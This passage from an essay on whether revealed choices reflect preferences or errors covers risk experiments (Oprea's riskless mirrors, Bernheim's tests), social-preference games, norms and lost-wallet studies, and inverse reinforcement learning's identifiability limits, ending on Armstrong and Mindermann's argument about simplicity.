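In studies published in 2024 and 2025, Humphrey and Kruse gave people arguments about the particular choices they had made, including possible motives for breaking the independence axiom, and then let them revise those choices. Many kept their original choices. Bayle and colleagues note that people kept breaking independence even after reading Savage's argument for it. Slovic and Tversky had found the same in 1974, but with only 29 people and imaginary payoffs.

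Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that the Ohio experiment had made the axioms look too attractive. It had placed them beside absurd rules and displayed the gambles in a way that hid any reason for breaking them. One such reason is regret, as in this pair of gambles:

| Chance | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
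| Gamble B | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both gambles offer a 20% chance of €30, but A offers a 42% chance of €9 and B only a 38% chance, so dominance requires choosing A. However, someone who chooses A and lands in the last column gets nothing and knows that B would have paid €30. When Graham Loomes and colleagues offered 90 people the same gambles for smaller sums in 1992, 42% of them chose B.

Herweg and colleagues ran their main experiment with 237 people in Bonn, mostly undergraduates. They left out the reversed rules, called the axioms "choice assistants", and let everyone reconsider every choice, including those that broke no axiom. The share who picked an axiom fell to 61% on average, ranging from 40% for branch independence to 83% for dominance. They counted a violation as a mistake if the participant ended up endorsing and obeying the axiom, and as intentional if she ended up rejecting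 it and still breaking it. About a quarter of the 948 person-axiom pairs fell into one of these groups, and about 70% of those were intentional. For dominance, mistakes and intentional violations were roughly equal in number.

These figures depend heavily on who is counted. When Herweg and colleagues included only people who had picked the axiom at the start, as Nielsen and Rehbeck had done, the intentional share fell from 73% to 43% for transitivity and from 45% to 13% for dominance.

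I would not trust either count on its own.

Leaving out people who never picked an axiom removes those most likely to reject it on purpose. But if they are included, a participant who turns down the axiom, violates it and then changes nothing counts as an intentional violator, even if she was tired or never understood the axiom. She counts as mistaken only if she later changes her gambles. In 71% of the violations classed as intentional, the participant had not changed her answer about the axiom since the start.

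### Removing the risk

These experiments all rely on people understanding an abstract rule. *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) avoids this by using the same gambles with the risk removed.

In one task, participants valued a set of 100 boxes, 90 holding $25 each and ten empty. In the lottery version, they would get the contents of one box opened at random, which is the same gamble as Ana's ticket. In the version Oprea calls a mirror, they would get the total in all the boxes divided by 100, which is $22.50 for certain. Even someone who strongly dislikes risk has no reason to accept less than $22.50 for the mirror.

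The 184 people in the main experiment still undervalued this mirror, much as they undervalued the lottery. They also overvalued mirrors in which only a few boxes held money, just as they overvalued lotteries with a small chance of winning. Prospect theory explains this pattern with its weighting function. Across the eight tasks that tested for the pattern, it was about 97% as strong without risk as with it.

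Something like loss aversion appeared too. Suppose half the boxes hold a gain of $14 and half a loss of $10. The mirror pays the average, (14 − 10)/2 = $2, for certain, so choosing $0 instead is a plain error. This kind of error was about 80% as strong as loss aversion in lotteries. People who departed furthest from the average payout in lotteries also tended to do so in mirrors, with a correlation of 0.68. Only 14% of participants showed the patterns in lotteries but not in mirrors.

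Oprea concluded that the patterns come largely from the difficulty of valuing complicated things, and that policymakers should not treat them as tastes. Using four boxes instead of 100 to make the arithmetic easier changed little. When the subjects were university students and the stakes were five times as high, the mirror patterns were weaker relative to the lottery ones, at 82% of their strength for the weighting pattern and 54% for loss aversion.

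Most participants chose between the boxes and a list of sure sums. Oprea used a different standard method of eliciting values with 100 other people, and this changed valuations about four times as much as removing the risk did. As with Lichtenstein and Slovic's bets, this makes it hard to treat a single stated value as a measure of someone's attitude to risk.

### Did people know there was no risk?

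People might also misprice a mirror because they mistake it for a lottery. Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025) looked again at Oprea's comprehension questions and found that 75% of participants had got some wrong. According to Simonsohn (2025), in *[125] “Complexity” 2*, the median participant among those who got them all right valued the lotteries largely as prospect theory predicts, but valued the mirrors at exactly the amount the mirrors paid out.

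Oprea replied that the result about medians was "knife edge", because when he pooled the tasks, the median error in the mirrors was only just zero, and many of the other valuations were wrong in the direction prospect theory predicts. Simonsohn, defending his own paper, answered that his team had calculated a separate median for each task, and that most of the mirror medians stayed the same in 150 random resamplings of the participants. He also counted people instead of using medians. Most of those who had passed the check sought risk in lotteries when gains were unlikely and avoided it when gains were likely, but they did not treat the mirrors this way. He accepts that some people who passed still mispriced mirrors in the predicted direction, which he attributes to remaining confusion and random answers. The count of people is still a good answer to the complaint about medians.

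Oprea also replied that people who miss comprehension questions are inattentive and take the same shortcuts in every task, so their errors with mirrors still reveal how they value lotteries. He added that the feedback after each question had corrected their misunderstandings, citing the improvement in accuracy over the four questions. New experiments can test both replies, which can't be settled by looking at medians.

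### Three tests of the same choices

Bernheim and colleagues ran such experiments as part of a comparison of ways to detect improvable choices, which covered more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. In the main experiment, 999 people chose between bags of coloured tickets. A typical choice was between a sure sum and an 80% chance of $30, which is worth $24 on average. The sure sum was $25 in half of the choices and $23 in the rest, so someone who cared only about averages would take it half the time. Participants took it about three quarters of the time. They were less cautious when the experimenters divided all the chances by five, which is the common ratio effect.

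Bernheim and colleagues then tested in three ways whether this caution could be improved on. They checked whether participants could fill in a table of each bag's chances and prizes, asked them to rate their confidence in each choice from 0 to 100, and gave them riskless versions of the same tasks.

| Test | Share of choices for the sure sum | What the test implies |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 75% with correct tables, 67% with incorrect ones | Misunderstanding does not explain the caution |
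| Confidence | 78% when confidence was at least 50, 43% when it was lower | Taking the gamble is the error |
| Riskless version | 76% with risk, 64% for the matching option without risk | Caution is the error |

The tests also gave conflicting evidence on whether the common ratio effect is a mistake or a taste. The effect was larger among people who filled in the tables correctly, and it reversed in choices made with low confidence. A similar effect appeared in the riskless tasks.

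The check of understanding is reliable for what it tests, but it misses many errors. Riskless tasks have a right answer, so the researchers could count the errors the check missed. About a quarter of the wrong choices came from people who had filled in the tables perfectly. Some of them probably distrusted their arithmetic and chose the option that needed none. Researchers could make the check more thorough by asking, for example, whether people know a gamble's average payout, but someone who doesn't care about averages might then fail a question that has no bearing on her choice.

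The confidence test fails for a different reason. In a follow-up experiment, 600 people rated possible reasons for their lack of confidence. For half of the risky choices, the top-rated reason was that the option they had chosen might turn out badly. A person can worry about that without doubting that she chose well. Reasons that suggest a poor decision, such as not understanding the options or using an unreliable shortcut, were rated highest for only 22% of the risky choices, compared with 52% of the riskless ones. With a more precise question about confidence, the figure for risky choices rose only to 38%. Unsure people may still respond less to the odds, as Enke and Graeber found, but low confidence is a poor reason to discard a choice.

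The riskless test depends on people realising that there is no risk. The table below shows the results of the riskless tasks when participants described the bags before choosing, split by whether their descriptions were correct. If participants made no errors, or their errors favoured neither option, the first column of figures would be 50% and the second zero.

| Riskless tasks | Took the option matching the sure sum | Gap resembling the common ratio effect |
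|---|---|---|
| Described the bags after all the choices | 64% | 14 points |
| Described the bags before each choice | 55% | 6 points |
| Before each choice, and wrongly described a risk | 71% | 23 points |
| Before each choice, and described no risk | 53% | 4 points |

The pattern was therefore strong among people who thought they were gambling and faint among those who knew they were not. Those who imagined a risk misunderstood the task, but their errors don't show that they would choose badly if the risk were real.

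To test Oprea's reply about inattention, Bernheim and colleagues also ran an experiment with 1,200 people that closely followed his format. If careless people took the same shortcuts everywhere, those who answered every comprehension question correctly should have been less cautious with real gambles. They were slightly more cautious, taking the sure sum 81% of the time versus 75% for everyone else. In the riskless tasks, they took the matching option 49% of the time, almost exactly as often as a perfect reasoner would. But in Oprea's own data, people who missed questions did show somewhat stronger patterns with real gambles, so the evidence is mixed. The evidence is less favorable to his reply about feedback. In the main experiment, people who had missed questions about riskless tasks were more likely to misdescribe those tasks later, even though the experimenters had corrected them.

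A little of the pattern remains among people who understood the riskless tasks, and distrust of their own arithmetic may explain some of it. In another experiment, 375 people chose between payments shown either as plain numbers or as formulas. In one set of tasks, they picked the larger payment 93% of the time when only the smaller one was a formula, but 84% when only the larger one was. This gap nearly disappeared in a second set, where the larger payment was on the other side of the screen.

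These results considerably weaken Oprea's case about caution over small sums and the common ratio effect. They bear less on loss aversion, because Bernheim and colleagues offered only gains.

### When a correction is justified

An observer has good grounds for correcting a choice when she can identify a misunderstanding behind it, such as mistaking a guaranteed payment for a gamble. She also has fairly good grounds when a person's choices among gambles are circular or depend on an irrelevant option, and the person revises them after seeing the conflict. The evidence does not justify treating caution over small sums, or Allais's choices, as mistakes in general. But it doesn't prove that they are tastes either, because the most reliable test misses many errors even when the right answer is only a matter of arithmetic.

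The same standard applies to claims that people have the wrong aims, though Bernheim and colleagues doubt that anyone can prove such claims. Suppose an economist thinks that people who drink a lot of soda care too little about their health. If she shows that they have false beliefs about the risks or never think about them, she has found a misunderstanding rather than a wrong aim. If they know all the consequences and still think the soda is worth it, she has no further facts to offer.

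The friend could check that Ana knows her ticket's odds, tell her that such tickets pay $22.50 on average, and ask again what she would sell it for. If she now asks for $22, her earlier price was a poor guide to how much she dislikes risk. If she still asks for $18, she may be making an error that nobody has found, but the friend has no good reason to overrule her.

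## Whether moral motives are one more kind of preference

The price Ana will pay for a lottery ticket affects only her own money, but the $20 she gives the shelter each month also affects other people. If she gives on principle, Sen would call her motive "commitment". Many economists would instead let her utility depend on the shelter's money as well as her own, and estimate how much she cares about other people from what she will pay to help them. If this works, moral motives are social preferences, which are preferences that depend on what other people get or intend. The test is whether a utility function fitted to her behaviour in one situation predicts what she does in another.

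### Refusing money and giving it away

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money with a responder. If the responder accepts, they split it that way, and if she refuses, neither gets anything. In the dictator game, the dictator decides how much to give and the recipient cannot refuse. Experimenters usually have strangers play once and anonymously, so nobody can earn a reputation or a favour in return. People who cared only about their own money would accept any positive offer as responders and give nothing as dictators.

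*Social Preferences* (Fehr and Charness, 2025) reviews three decades of these experiments. Many responders refuse low offers, and proposers offer about 40% of the money on average, often because they expect low offers to be refused. Dictators, whose recipients can't refuse, still give about 20%. Similar behaviour has appeared at stakes of up to $10,000.

Joseph Henrich and colleagues took the ultimatum game to 15 small-scale societies and reported in 2001 that self-interest failed to predict behaviour in any of them. Average offers ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of Peru, who refused almost no offers, to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Among the Au and the Gnau of Papua New Guinea, people sometimes refused offers of more than half. Henrich and colleagues linked these refusals to a local custom in which accepting a large gift creates a debt.

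### Changing the price of giving

If generosity is a preference, people should respond to its price. Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, had 176 economics students divide tokens with a stranger under eight or eleven sets of prices. In one decision, each of 40 tokens was worth three points to the student and one to the stranger, and the students gave away 8 tokens on average. When each token was worth one point to the student and three to the stranger, they gave away 12.8.

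Only 18 students broke any of the revealed preference axioms, and only three had an efficiency index below 0.95. Random choosers would have broken at least one axiom 78% of the time with eight decisions and 95% with eleven. But the students' aims differed widely. About 23% kept everything, 14% always equalised the payoffs, and 6% gave each token to whoever would get more points from it. The rest came close to one of these patterns.

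Engle-Warnick and Mishagina (2016) ran a harder test in *Insensitivity to Prices in a Dictator Game*, using 41 sets of prices, and got less orderly results. A substantial number of people violated the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP). The most common pattern was to choose as if extreme prices were more moderate than they were.

Even perfectly consistent choices would not reveal why people give. A student who equalises every payoff because she likes equality makes the same choices as one who thinks equal division is the rule. They may choose differently once the rule changes, so an observer who has seen them in only one kind of game can't predict what both will do.

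### A formula for disliking inequality

Altruism can't explain why a responder refuses money when refusing also hurts the proposer, and spite can't explain why dictators give. In 1999, Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a formula that allows for both. If Ana gets x and the other person gets y, her utility is

U = x − α·max(y − x, 0) − β·max(x − y, 0)

The weight α measures how much she dislikes being behind, and β how much she dislikes being ahead. Suppose somebody offers her 2 out of 10. Accepting leaves her 6 behind, so her utility is 2 − 6α, while refusing leaves both with nothing and gives her a utility of zero. She refuses if α is greater than one third.

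| Offer out of 10 | Utility of accepting | She refuses if |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 − 8α | α > 0.125 |
| 2 | 2 − 6α | α > 0.33 |
| 3 | 3 − 4α | α > 0.75 |
| 4 | 4 − 2α | α > 2 |

As a dictator, Ana loses a dollar for each dollar she gives but narrows the gap by two dollars, which is worth 2β to her. So she gives half if β is greater than one half and nothing if it is less. Capraro, Halpern and Perc report in *From outcome-based to language-based preferences* that dictators' gifts do cluster at zero and at half, though the formula doesn't explain the gifts in between.

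The formula can also explain why fair-minded people act selfishly in markets. Suppose a second responder faces the same offer of 2, and the proposer needs only one of them to accept. If Ana expects her rival to accept, refusing would lose her the chance of getting 2 and still leave the proposer with 8. She accepts, however much she dislikes being behind. In experiments with competing responders, responders refuse much less often.

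Andreoni and Miller found some direct evidence that some people dislike having less than others. They gave 34 students fixed divisions of tokens, such as 10 for the student and 130 for a stranger, and let them lower the value of every token. Eight students did so for at least one division that favoured the stranger, although this also reduced their own payoff.

But other people will give up money even when doing so leaves them with less than someone else. When Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin (2002) offered students a choice between 400 each and a division that gave them 375 and the other person 750, half chose the unequal division. A wish to increase the total can explain that choice, while a dislike of inequality can't. In samples of the general population, more people dislike inequality and fewer are selfish than in student samples. In the studies that Fehr and Charness compare, 29% to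 58% of students were selfish, compared with 5% to 20% of people in broader samples that took the same test.

The weights also depend on the game. Salvatore Nunnari and Massimiliano Pozzi (2022) combined 297 estimates from 41 articles. In dictator games, the average α was 0.27, which implies that a typical person would accept 2 out of 10. In games where both players make choices, it was 0.73, which implies that she would refuse that offer. Some of the difference may come from comparing different groups of people, but Fehr and Charness suggest that players in the second kind of game are more likely to see each other as opponents.

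Armin Falk and colleagues (2003) found a similar problem in the ultimatum game. When a proposer could offer either 2 or 5 out of 10 and chose 2, responders refused 44% of the time. When 2 was the only offer the proposer could make, responders refused 18% of the time. Accepting the offer of 2 led to the same payoffs in both cases, and so did refusing it, so Fehr and Schmidt's formula can't account for the difference.

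Rabin had proposed a remedy in 1993:

U = own money + k × (how kind she thinks the other person is) × (how kind she is)

Here k is the weight Ana gives to fairness, and unkindness counts as negative kindness. Returning kindness for kindness, or unkindness for unkindness, therefore adds to her utility. This makes Falk's result compatible with maximising utility, but it also raises Hausman's objection to revealed preference again. To infer Ana's values from a refusal, an observer must know what she believed about the proposer's intentions.

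### Choosing not to know

In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), Dana, Weber and Kuang tested whether generous people want fair outcomes. Dictators in their experiment chose either $6 for themselves and $1 for a stranger, or $5 each. Seventy-four percent chose $5 each. Other dictators knew that one option would give them $6 and the other $5, but not what the stranger would get. In half the cases, the payoffs were the same as before. In the other half, the option that gave the dictator $6 was also better for the stranger. Dictators could click a button to find out, for free, which case they were in.

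Someone who prefers $5 each to $6 for herself and $1 for the stranger has good reason to click and find out whether their interests conflict. If they do, she can be fair, and if they don't, she can take the $6 with a clear conscience. Yet of the 16 dictators whose interests did conflict with the stranger's, half never clicked, and all of those took the $6. Only six of the 16 (37.5%) chose fairly. The sample was small, but Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed the finding in an experiment where even the experimenters could not link people to their choices.

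One explanation is that people want to think well of themselves. In a model that Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole published in 2006, a person's utility from a good deed has three parts:

(value to her of the good done) − (cost to her) + (value of looking good)

The audience can be other people or Ana's own later self, who remembers what she did better than why. Suppose Ana values the stranger's extra $4 at 60 cents and her good opinion of herself at 50 cents. If she knows the payoffs, the fair option costs her $1 and is worth $1.10 to her, so she takes it. If she doesn't know them, clicking to find out will lead her to pay $1 half the time for a result she values at 60 cents, an average loss of 20 cents. She will click only if staying ignorant would damage her self-image by more than 20 cents.

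Later studies found a smaller effect and cast doubt on this explanation. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined 56 comparisons covering 6,531 people. On average, 40% of people avoided the information, and the option to avoid it reduced generous choices from 57% to about 41%. Christine Exley and Judd Kessler (2023) had people allocate money between two strangers, so they had no selfish choice to excuse. If people stay ignorant to hide their selfishness from themselves, the avoidance should have disappeared, but it fell by only 14% to 34%. Much of the rest seemed to come from inattention, confusion, or reluctance to choose between two people.

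Zachary Grossman (2014) found that defaults matter too. About 45% of dictators stayed ignorant when they had to click to learn the payoffs, but only 3% did when they had to click to avoid learning them. Failing to click is therefore weak evidence of bad faith. It is also a poor basis for calling someone's generosity an illusion, since many people who didn't look might have chosen fairly if the screen had shown them the payoffs.

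### Norms with the payoffs held fixed

John List (2007) gave dictators $10 and recipients $5, and let the dictators give the recipients up to $5 more. About 70% gave something, most often $2.50. Another group of dictators could also take $1 from the recipient. Only 20% of them took the dollar, but gifts no longer clustered at $2.50, and the most common choice was to give nothing. As with Sen's last apple, adding an option that most people rejected changed how they chose among the others.

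A norm could explain this if people think it less mean to keep all their own money when they could have taken someone else's. Krupka and Weber measured the norm separately in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, to avoid inventing it after seeing the choices. They described a situation to people who would not be making the choice, and asked them to rate each possible action from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". They paid the raters for matching other people's answers, so a rater did best to report what she thought others would consider appropriate, even if she disagreed.

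Krupka and Weber then modelled the choices of a different group of people with the formula

U(action) = (value of the money it brings) + γ × (its appropriateness)

Appropriateness runs from −1 to 1, and γ is how much the person cares about it. Two actions can bring everyone the same money and still have different utilities. Krupka and Weber could use these ratings to explain most of the changes in behaviour across several versions of the dictator game, including List's. The amount people were willing to pay to act appropriately was also fairly constant, at roughly $5. In *Identifying social norms using coordination games*, Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2015) collected ratings from dictators, recipients and outsiders and found that the three groups agreed, so the measure doesn't seem to depend on who stands to gain.

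Some changes of setting have no reliable effect. In Krupka and Weber's experiment, dictators were more generous when they had to take money from the recipient than when they started with all the money. Several other experiments found no such difference.

The evidence that wording affects choices is firmer. Valerio Capraro and David Rand (2018) had people choose between equal payments for three participants, themselves included, and unequal payments with a larger total. People were more likely to choose the larger total when it was labelled "more generous", and more likely to choose the equal payments when those were labelled "more fair". In Uri Gneezy's (2005) game, many people passed up money they could get only by lying to a stranger. People chose differently between the same sums when no lie was involved, so concern for the stranger's payoff can't be the whole reason for their honesty.

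Capraro and colleagues conclude that utility must depend partly on the language used to describe an action. This could again make the theory too flexible, but Krupka and Weber's method limits that risk because its ratings come from people who haven't seen the choices.

### Helping to feel better

Psychological egoism holds that everything people do ultimately aims at their own good, even when they pay to help a stranger. If this is right, someone who donates to a shelter does so to avoid guilt or to enjoy feeling generous, and helping the shelter matters to her only as a means to that end.

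The psychologist Daniel Batson looked for cases where egoism and altruism predict different behaviour. In an experiment published in 1981, 44 women watched another student, Elaine, apparently receive painful electric shocks. They could offer to take her place. If they declined, some would have to keep watching, while others could leave after the first two of ten rounds. Batson and colleagues led half of the women to believe that Elaine's values and interests were much like their own, to make them feel more for her.

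| Share who took Elaine's place | Could leave early | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seemed different | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine seemed similar | 91% | 82% |

Women who thought Elaine was different from them mostly left when leaving was easy, which suggests that when they did help, they did it to spare themselves an unpleasant sight. Those who thought she was similar to them helped even when leaving was easy.

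But leaving the room doesn't stop someone from feeling sad about what she saw. Robert Cialdini and colleagues argued in 1987 that people who feel for a victim help in order to cheer themselves up. When they convinced participants that a pill had temporarily frozen their mood, so that helping could not improve it, feeling for the victim no longer led to much more help. Batson's group replied in 1989 with experiments in which people expected something else to cheer them up soon, and those who felt for the victim still helped. These studies make it difficult to believe that relief explains all helping, though they were small and can't rule out every possible private reward. They also concern sympathy for a particular person, so they reveal little about people who help on principle.

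In the economist James Andreoni's 1990 model of charity, donors care about how much the charity receives, but they also get a private reward, a "warm glow", from giving. Suppose Ana gives a shelter $20 a month, and the city starts taxing her $5 a month and passing it on to the shelter. If she cares only about her own money and the shelter's income, she should cut her gift to $15, because that leaves both unchanged. If she cuts it by less, she cares about giving as well as about the result.

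Heidi Crumpler and Philip Grossman (2008) tested whether people give to a charity even when their gifts don't change how much it receives. Students divided $10 between themselves and a charity of their choice, and the experimenters reduced their own donation by the amount each student gave, so that the charity always received $10. The students still gave away about 20% of their money on average. A utility function that contains only payoffs can't explain those gifts, unless the students misunderstood the rules or wanted to save the experimenters money.

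"Warm glow" names the extra term but doesn't explain it. A student who enjoyed giving and one who thought she ought to give when asked would have behaved alike, much as pleasure and duty can both lead people to vote. People also give to look good to others, especially when there is an audience. In an experiment by Mari Rege and Kjetil Telle (2004), people contributed 34% of their money to a common fund in private, and 68% when they had to write the amount on a blackboard in front of the group.

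### The lost wallets

Laboratory games are artificial, and players know that researchers are watching. Alain Cohn and colleagues (2019) avoided both problems by handing in more than 17,000 "lost" wallets at banks, hotels, post offices and other public places in 40 countries. Each wallet was a transparent case holding a grocery list, a key, and business cards with the supposed owner's name and email address. Some also contained the equivalent of $13.45. The researchers recorded whether the employee who took the wallet contacted the owner.

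Employees reported 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with money. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, the researchers also tested wallets with a larger sum.

| Money in the wallet | Reported in these three countries |
|---|---|
| None | 46% |
| $13.45 | 61% |
| $94.15 | 72% |

Most economists who tried to predict the results did not expect this. It also does not follow from simply adding the owner's payoff to the finder's utility. Suppose a finder values each of the owner's dollars as much as w dollars of her own, where w is less than 1. Keeping a wallet with m dollars gains her m and costs the owner m, so the money adds m(1 − w) to the appeal of keeping it. That amount grows with m, so more money should mean fewer returns.

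Finders did care about the owner. In the same three countries, they were about nine percentage points more likely to report a wallet with money if it also held a key, which was useless to them but valuable to its owner. To explain the effect of the money, Cohn and colleagues proposed that finders dislike seeing themselves as thieves. People they surveyed said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing if it held more money. Their answers fit a social norm as well as they fit a model of self-image, since most people would presumably judge someone who kept $94 more harshly than someone who kept $13.

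Reporting by email is also only one way of being honest. When Qian Yang and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in China, employees sent about as few emails as in the original study. But when the researchers went back for the wallets, they found that employees had kept many more of them safe than they had reported by email.

### Reading moral values from one setting

A utility function that includes other people's payoffs can explain why people refuse unfair offers, give more when giving is cheap, and accept bad offers when they have competitors. Adding beliefs about intentions explains why they forgive a proposer who had no choice. But payoffs and intentions are not enough to explain List's dictators, honesty that costs money, gifts that leave the charity no better off, or the returned wallets. For these, utility must also depend on what an action means to the person taking it or to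 others, as it does in Krupka and Weber's formula, which includes norms, and in models of self-image. The evidence is better for norms than for self-image. Fehr and Charness judge that self-image has a limited influence on generosity in the laboratory, while concern for how one looks to others has a strong influence.

Moral motives can count as preferences in the thin sense that an economist can write a utility function that includes them. But nobody can apply that function to a new situation without knowing the norms there. Fehr and Charness distinguish preferences, which belong to individuals, from norms, which belong to groups, and point out that few studies have measured both. They add that people may absorb a group's norms as their own preferences, a process that researchers barely understand.

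People can also care equally about fairness but disagree about what it requires. Alexander Cappelen and colleagues (2007) had participants invest money at rates of return assigned by chance, then divide the joint proceeds in pairs. They estimated that 44% favoured equal shares, 38% favoured shares in proportion to what each had invested, and 18% thought each person should keep what she had produced, including any gains due to luck. Someone who earns more and shares none of it may be selfish, or she may think she is entitled to keep it.

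Choices in games give some information about people's values in other settings. In a Swiss study that Fehr and Charness describe, people with above-average incomes who disliked inequality in the laboratory were much more likely than selfish ones to support redistribution in referendums. But when Matteo Galizzi and Daniel Navarro-Martinez (2019) compared people's choices in games with their responses to requests for help or donations outside the laboratory, the games predicted very little. A broad attitude to inequality may predict how people vote better than how they respond to a particular request, which has its own norms.

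Ana may split $10 equally with a stranger without valuing his dollar as much as her own. An observer could test this by making the split private, raising the price of giving, or arranging for the stranger to get the same amount whatever Ana does. If she gives less when giving costs more and stops when her gift no longer helps, she probably cares about what the stranger gets. If she still gives when it makes no difference to him, some of her generosity comes from a norm or from how she wants to see herself, and she may be much less generous where nobody expects a gift.

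## Whether preferences can be told apart from errors by watching behaviour

An observer who changes the price of giving must work out what Ana's response implies about Ana's values. Computer scientists have automated this kind of inference. In reinforcement learning, a program receives a reward function, which scores states or actions, and learns by trial and error to get high scores. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published methods for the reverse problem, inverse reinforcement learning, which is to infer a reward function from behaviour. These methods have to assume something about how well people pursue what they want. If an observer could also learn from behaviour how well people do this, she could correct their errors without deciding in advance what counts as an error.

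### From routes to rewards

A program that learns from taxi drivers needs a description of the city as a set of states, such as junctions, and the actions available in each, such as the roads out of it. It also needs the probability that each action leads to each next state, and a discount factor. The reward function scores every action in every state, usually by adding up features such as minutes, tolls and sharp turns, each with its own weight. The program has to find the weights. To do so it needs a planner, the process that turns a reward function into behaviour. The most common choice is the softmax rule, applied to long-run values:

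Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + δ × [average of V(s′) over the states s′ that may follow]

V(s) = log [sum of exp(Q(s,a)) over all actions a]

P(a in state s) = exp(Q(s,a)) / [sum of exp(Q(s,b)) over all actions b]

Here r is the reward and δ the discount factor. Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a now and following the same rule afterwards, and V(s) is the value of being in state s. In a widely used version of the method, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues developed between 2008 and 2010, the search runs as follows:

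1. Guess the weights.
2. Solve the equations for Q and V, which gives the probability of each action.
3. Calculate how many minutes, tolls and turns a driver who followed those probabilities would build up on average.
4. Compare these totals with the real drivers' totals. If the real drivers made fewer sharp turns, lower the weight on sharp turns.
5. Repeat until the totals match.

Ziebart's group applied an early version to taxi drivers in Pittsburgh in 2008 and correctly predicted nearly 80% of routes not used in training. By 2024, researchers had fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips.

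Economists had already reached the same equations in a different way. In 1987, John Rust modelled when the maintenance chief of a bus company would replace worn engines, weighing the cost of a new engine against the risk of breakdowns. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that his kind of model and Ziebart's produce the same choice probabilities. Economists attribute the randomness in choices to influences that the observer can't see. In the machine learning version, the person gets a bonus for being unpredictable, but Rawat and Rust doubt that people value unpredictability.

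### What stays hidden even when people are rational

Suppose a college offers a one-evening class every month and gives those who attend a certificate the next day. Ana's discount factor is 0.9 a day, and an evening at home is worth 8 to her. If the class is worth nothing in itself and the certificate is worth 10, attending is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the class is worth 9 and the certificate nothing, attending is also worth 9. Either way, the softmax rule predicts that she will attend 73% of the time.

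The general form of this ambiguity is

r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + δ × [average of h(s′) over the states s′ that may follow] − h(s)

where h can give each state any number at all. In the example, h is 10 for the state in which Ana is waiting for her certificate, and zero otherwise. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the theorem that, for a known discount factor and known transition probabilities, softmax behaviour narrows the reward function down to a family of this form and no further. The reason, as *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains, is that behaviour depends only on the differences between the values of the actions available in a state. A change that adds the same amount to all of them leaves no trace.

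The ambiguity matters only when circumstances change. If the college stops issuing certificates, Ana will almost never attend under the first reward function, but she will still attend 73% of the time under the second.

Patience raises a similar problem. Attending is also worth 9 to Ana if she values the certificate at 18 and has a discount factor of 0.5. An observer who doesn't know how patient she is therefore can't tell whether she cares moderately about the certificate or cares a great deal but discounts the future heavily.

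More varied data can help with both problems. If the certificate took two days to arrive, the patient Ana would attend 52% of the time and the impatient Ana 3%. Rawat and Rust report a proof by Haoyang Cao and colleagues (2021) that watching someone in two sufficiently different environments determines her rewards up to a constant. They also cite a 2024 result that observing people who plan over different horizons can reveal both rewards and discount factors.

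Another remedy is to assume that one reward in each state is known. With ten states and three actions in each, there are 30 rewards to find but only 20 independent choice probabilities. Knowing one reward per state leaves 20 to find. In a 2026 study of people who read serial fiction in paid instalments, the researchers set the value of giving up on the story to zero. But if such an assumption is wrong, the model can fit the behaviour perfectly and still get the rewards wrong. For example, an observer who assumes that Ana's certificate is worthless will conclude that she loves the class.

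Sometimes the observer knows exactly what a person wants and can use the person's choices to infer their beliefs instead. A professional tennis player presumably wants to win the game, so economists have used players' serves to estimate how they think the direction of a serve affects their chances. This partly answers Hausman's objection about unknown beliefs, but the method works only when the person's aim is not in doubt.

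### Four explanations for a slice of cake

All these remedies assume that the planner is known. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the ambiguity that remains under a given planner from the risk that the assumed planner is wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether an observer could infer both a person's planner and her reward function without knowing how rational she is.

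Suppose Ana takes a slice of cake whenever the canteen has one. At least four explanations fit.

| Explanation | Score for cake | Score for no cake | How she decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wants it and is rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the higher score |
| She doesn't care and acts by reflex | 0 | 0 | Takes cake whatever the scores are |
| She hates it and always chooses the worst | −1 | 0 | Takes the lower score |
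| She wants to diet and is weak-willed | 0 | 1 | Takes the higher score unless cake is within reach |

A friend who accepts the first explanation will save Ana a slice. One who accepts either of the last two will hide it.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour when given that reward function. The planner can simply ignore the reward function and output the behaviour. Observing Ana's behaviour therefore rules out no reward function. Building on work by Tom Everitt and colleagues, they add that this can lead someone trying to help Ana to serve her badly. The helper's loss is how far she falls short of the best she could have done for Ana. Whatever she does, her loss is at least half of the largest possible loss under some reward function that Ana's behaviour doesn't rule out.

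Watching for longer would not show the observer which explanation is right. Suppose the canteen starts taking orders a day ahead, and Ana orders fruit. This refutes the simplest version of the first explanation, but its defender can say that Ana wants fruit when she orders ahead and cake when she is standing in front of it, and gets what she wants both times. The second explanation can be kept by adding another reflex, and the third by supposing that she hates whichever dessert she picks at the time she picks it. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what Ana would do in every situation, so further watching would tell her nothing new. In the evening class example, a change of circumstances separated the candidate reward functions because the planner was fixed, but a planner that can be anything can be adjusted to fit each new observation.

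### Whether simplicity can decide

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that simplicity does not help here, even though the third explanation looks contrived. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, a standard measure called Kolmogorov complexity.

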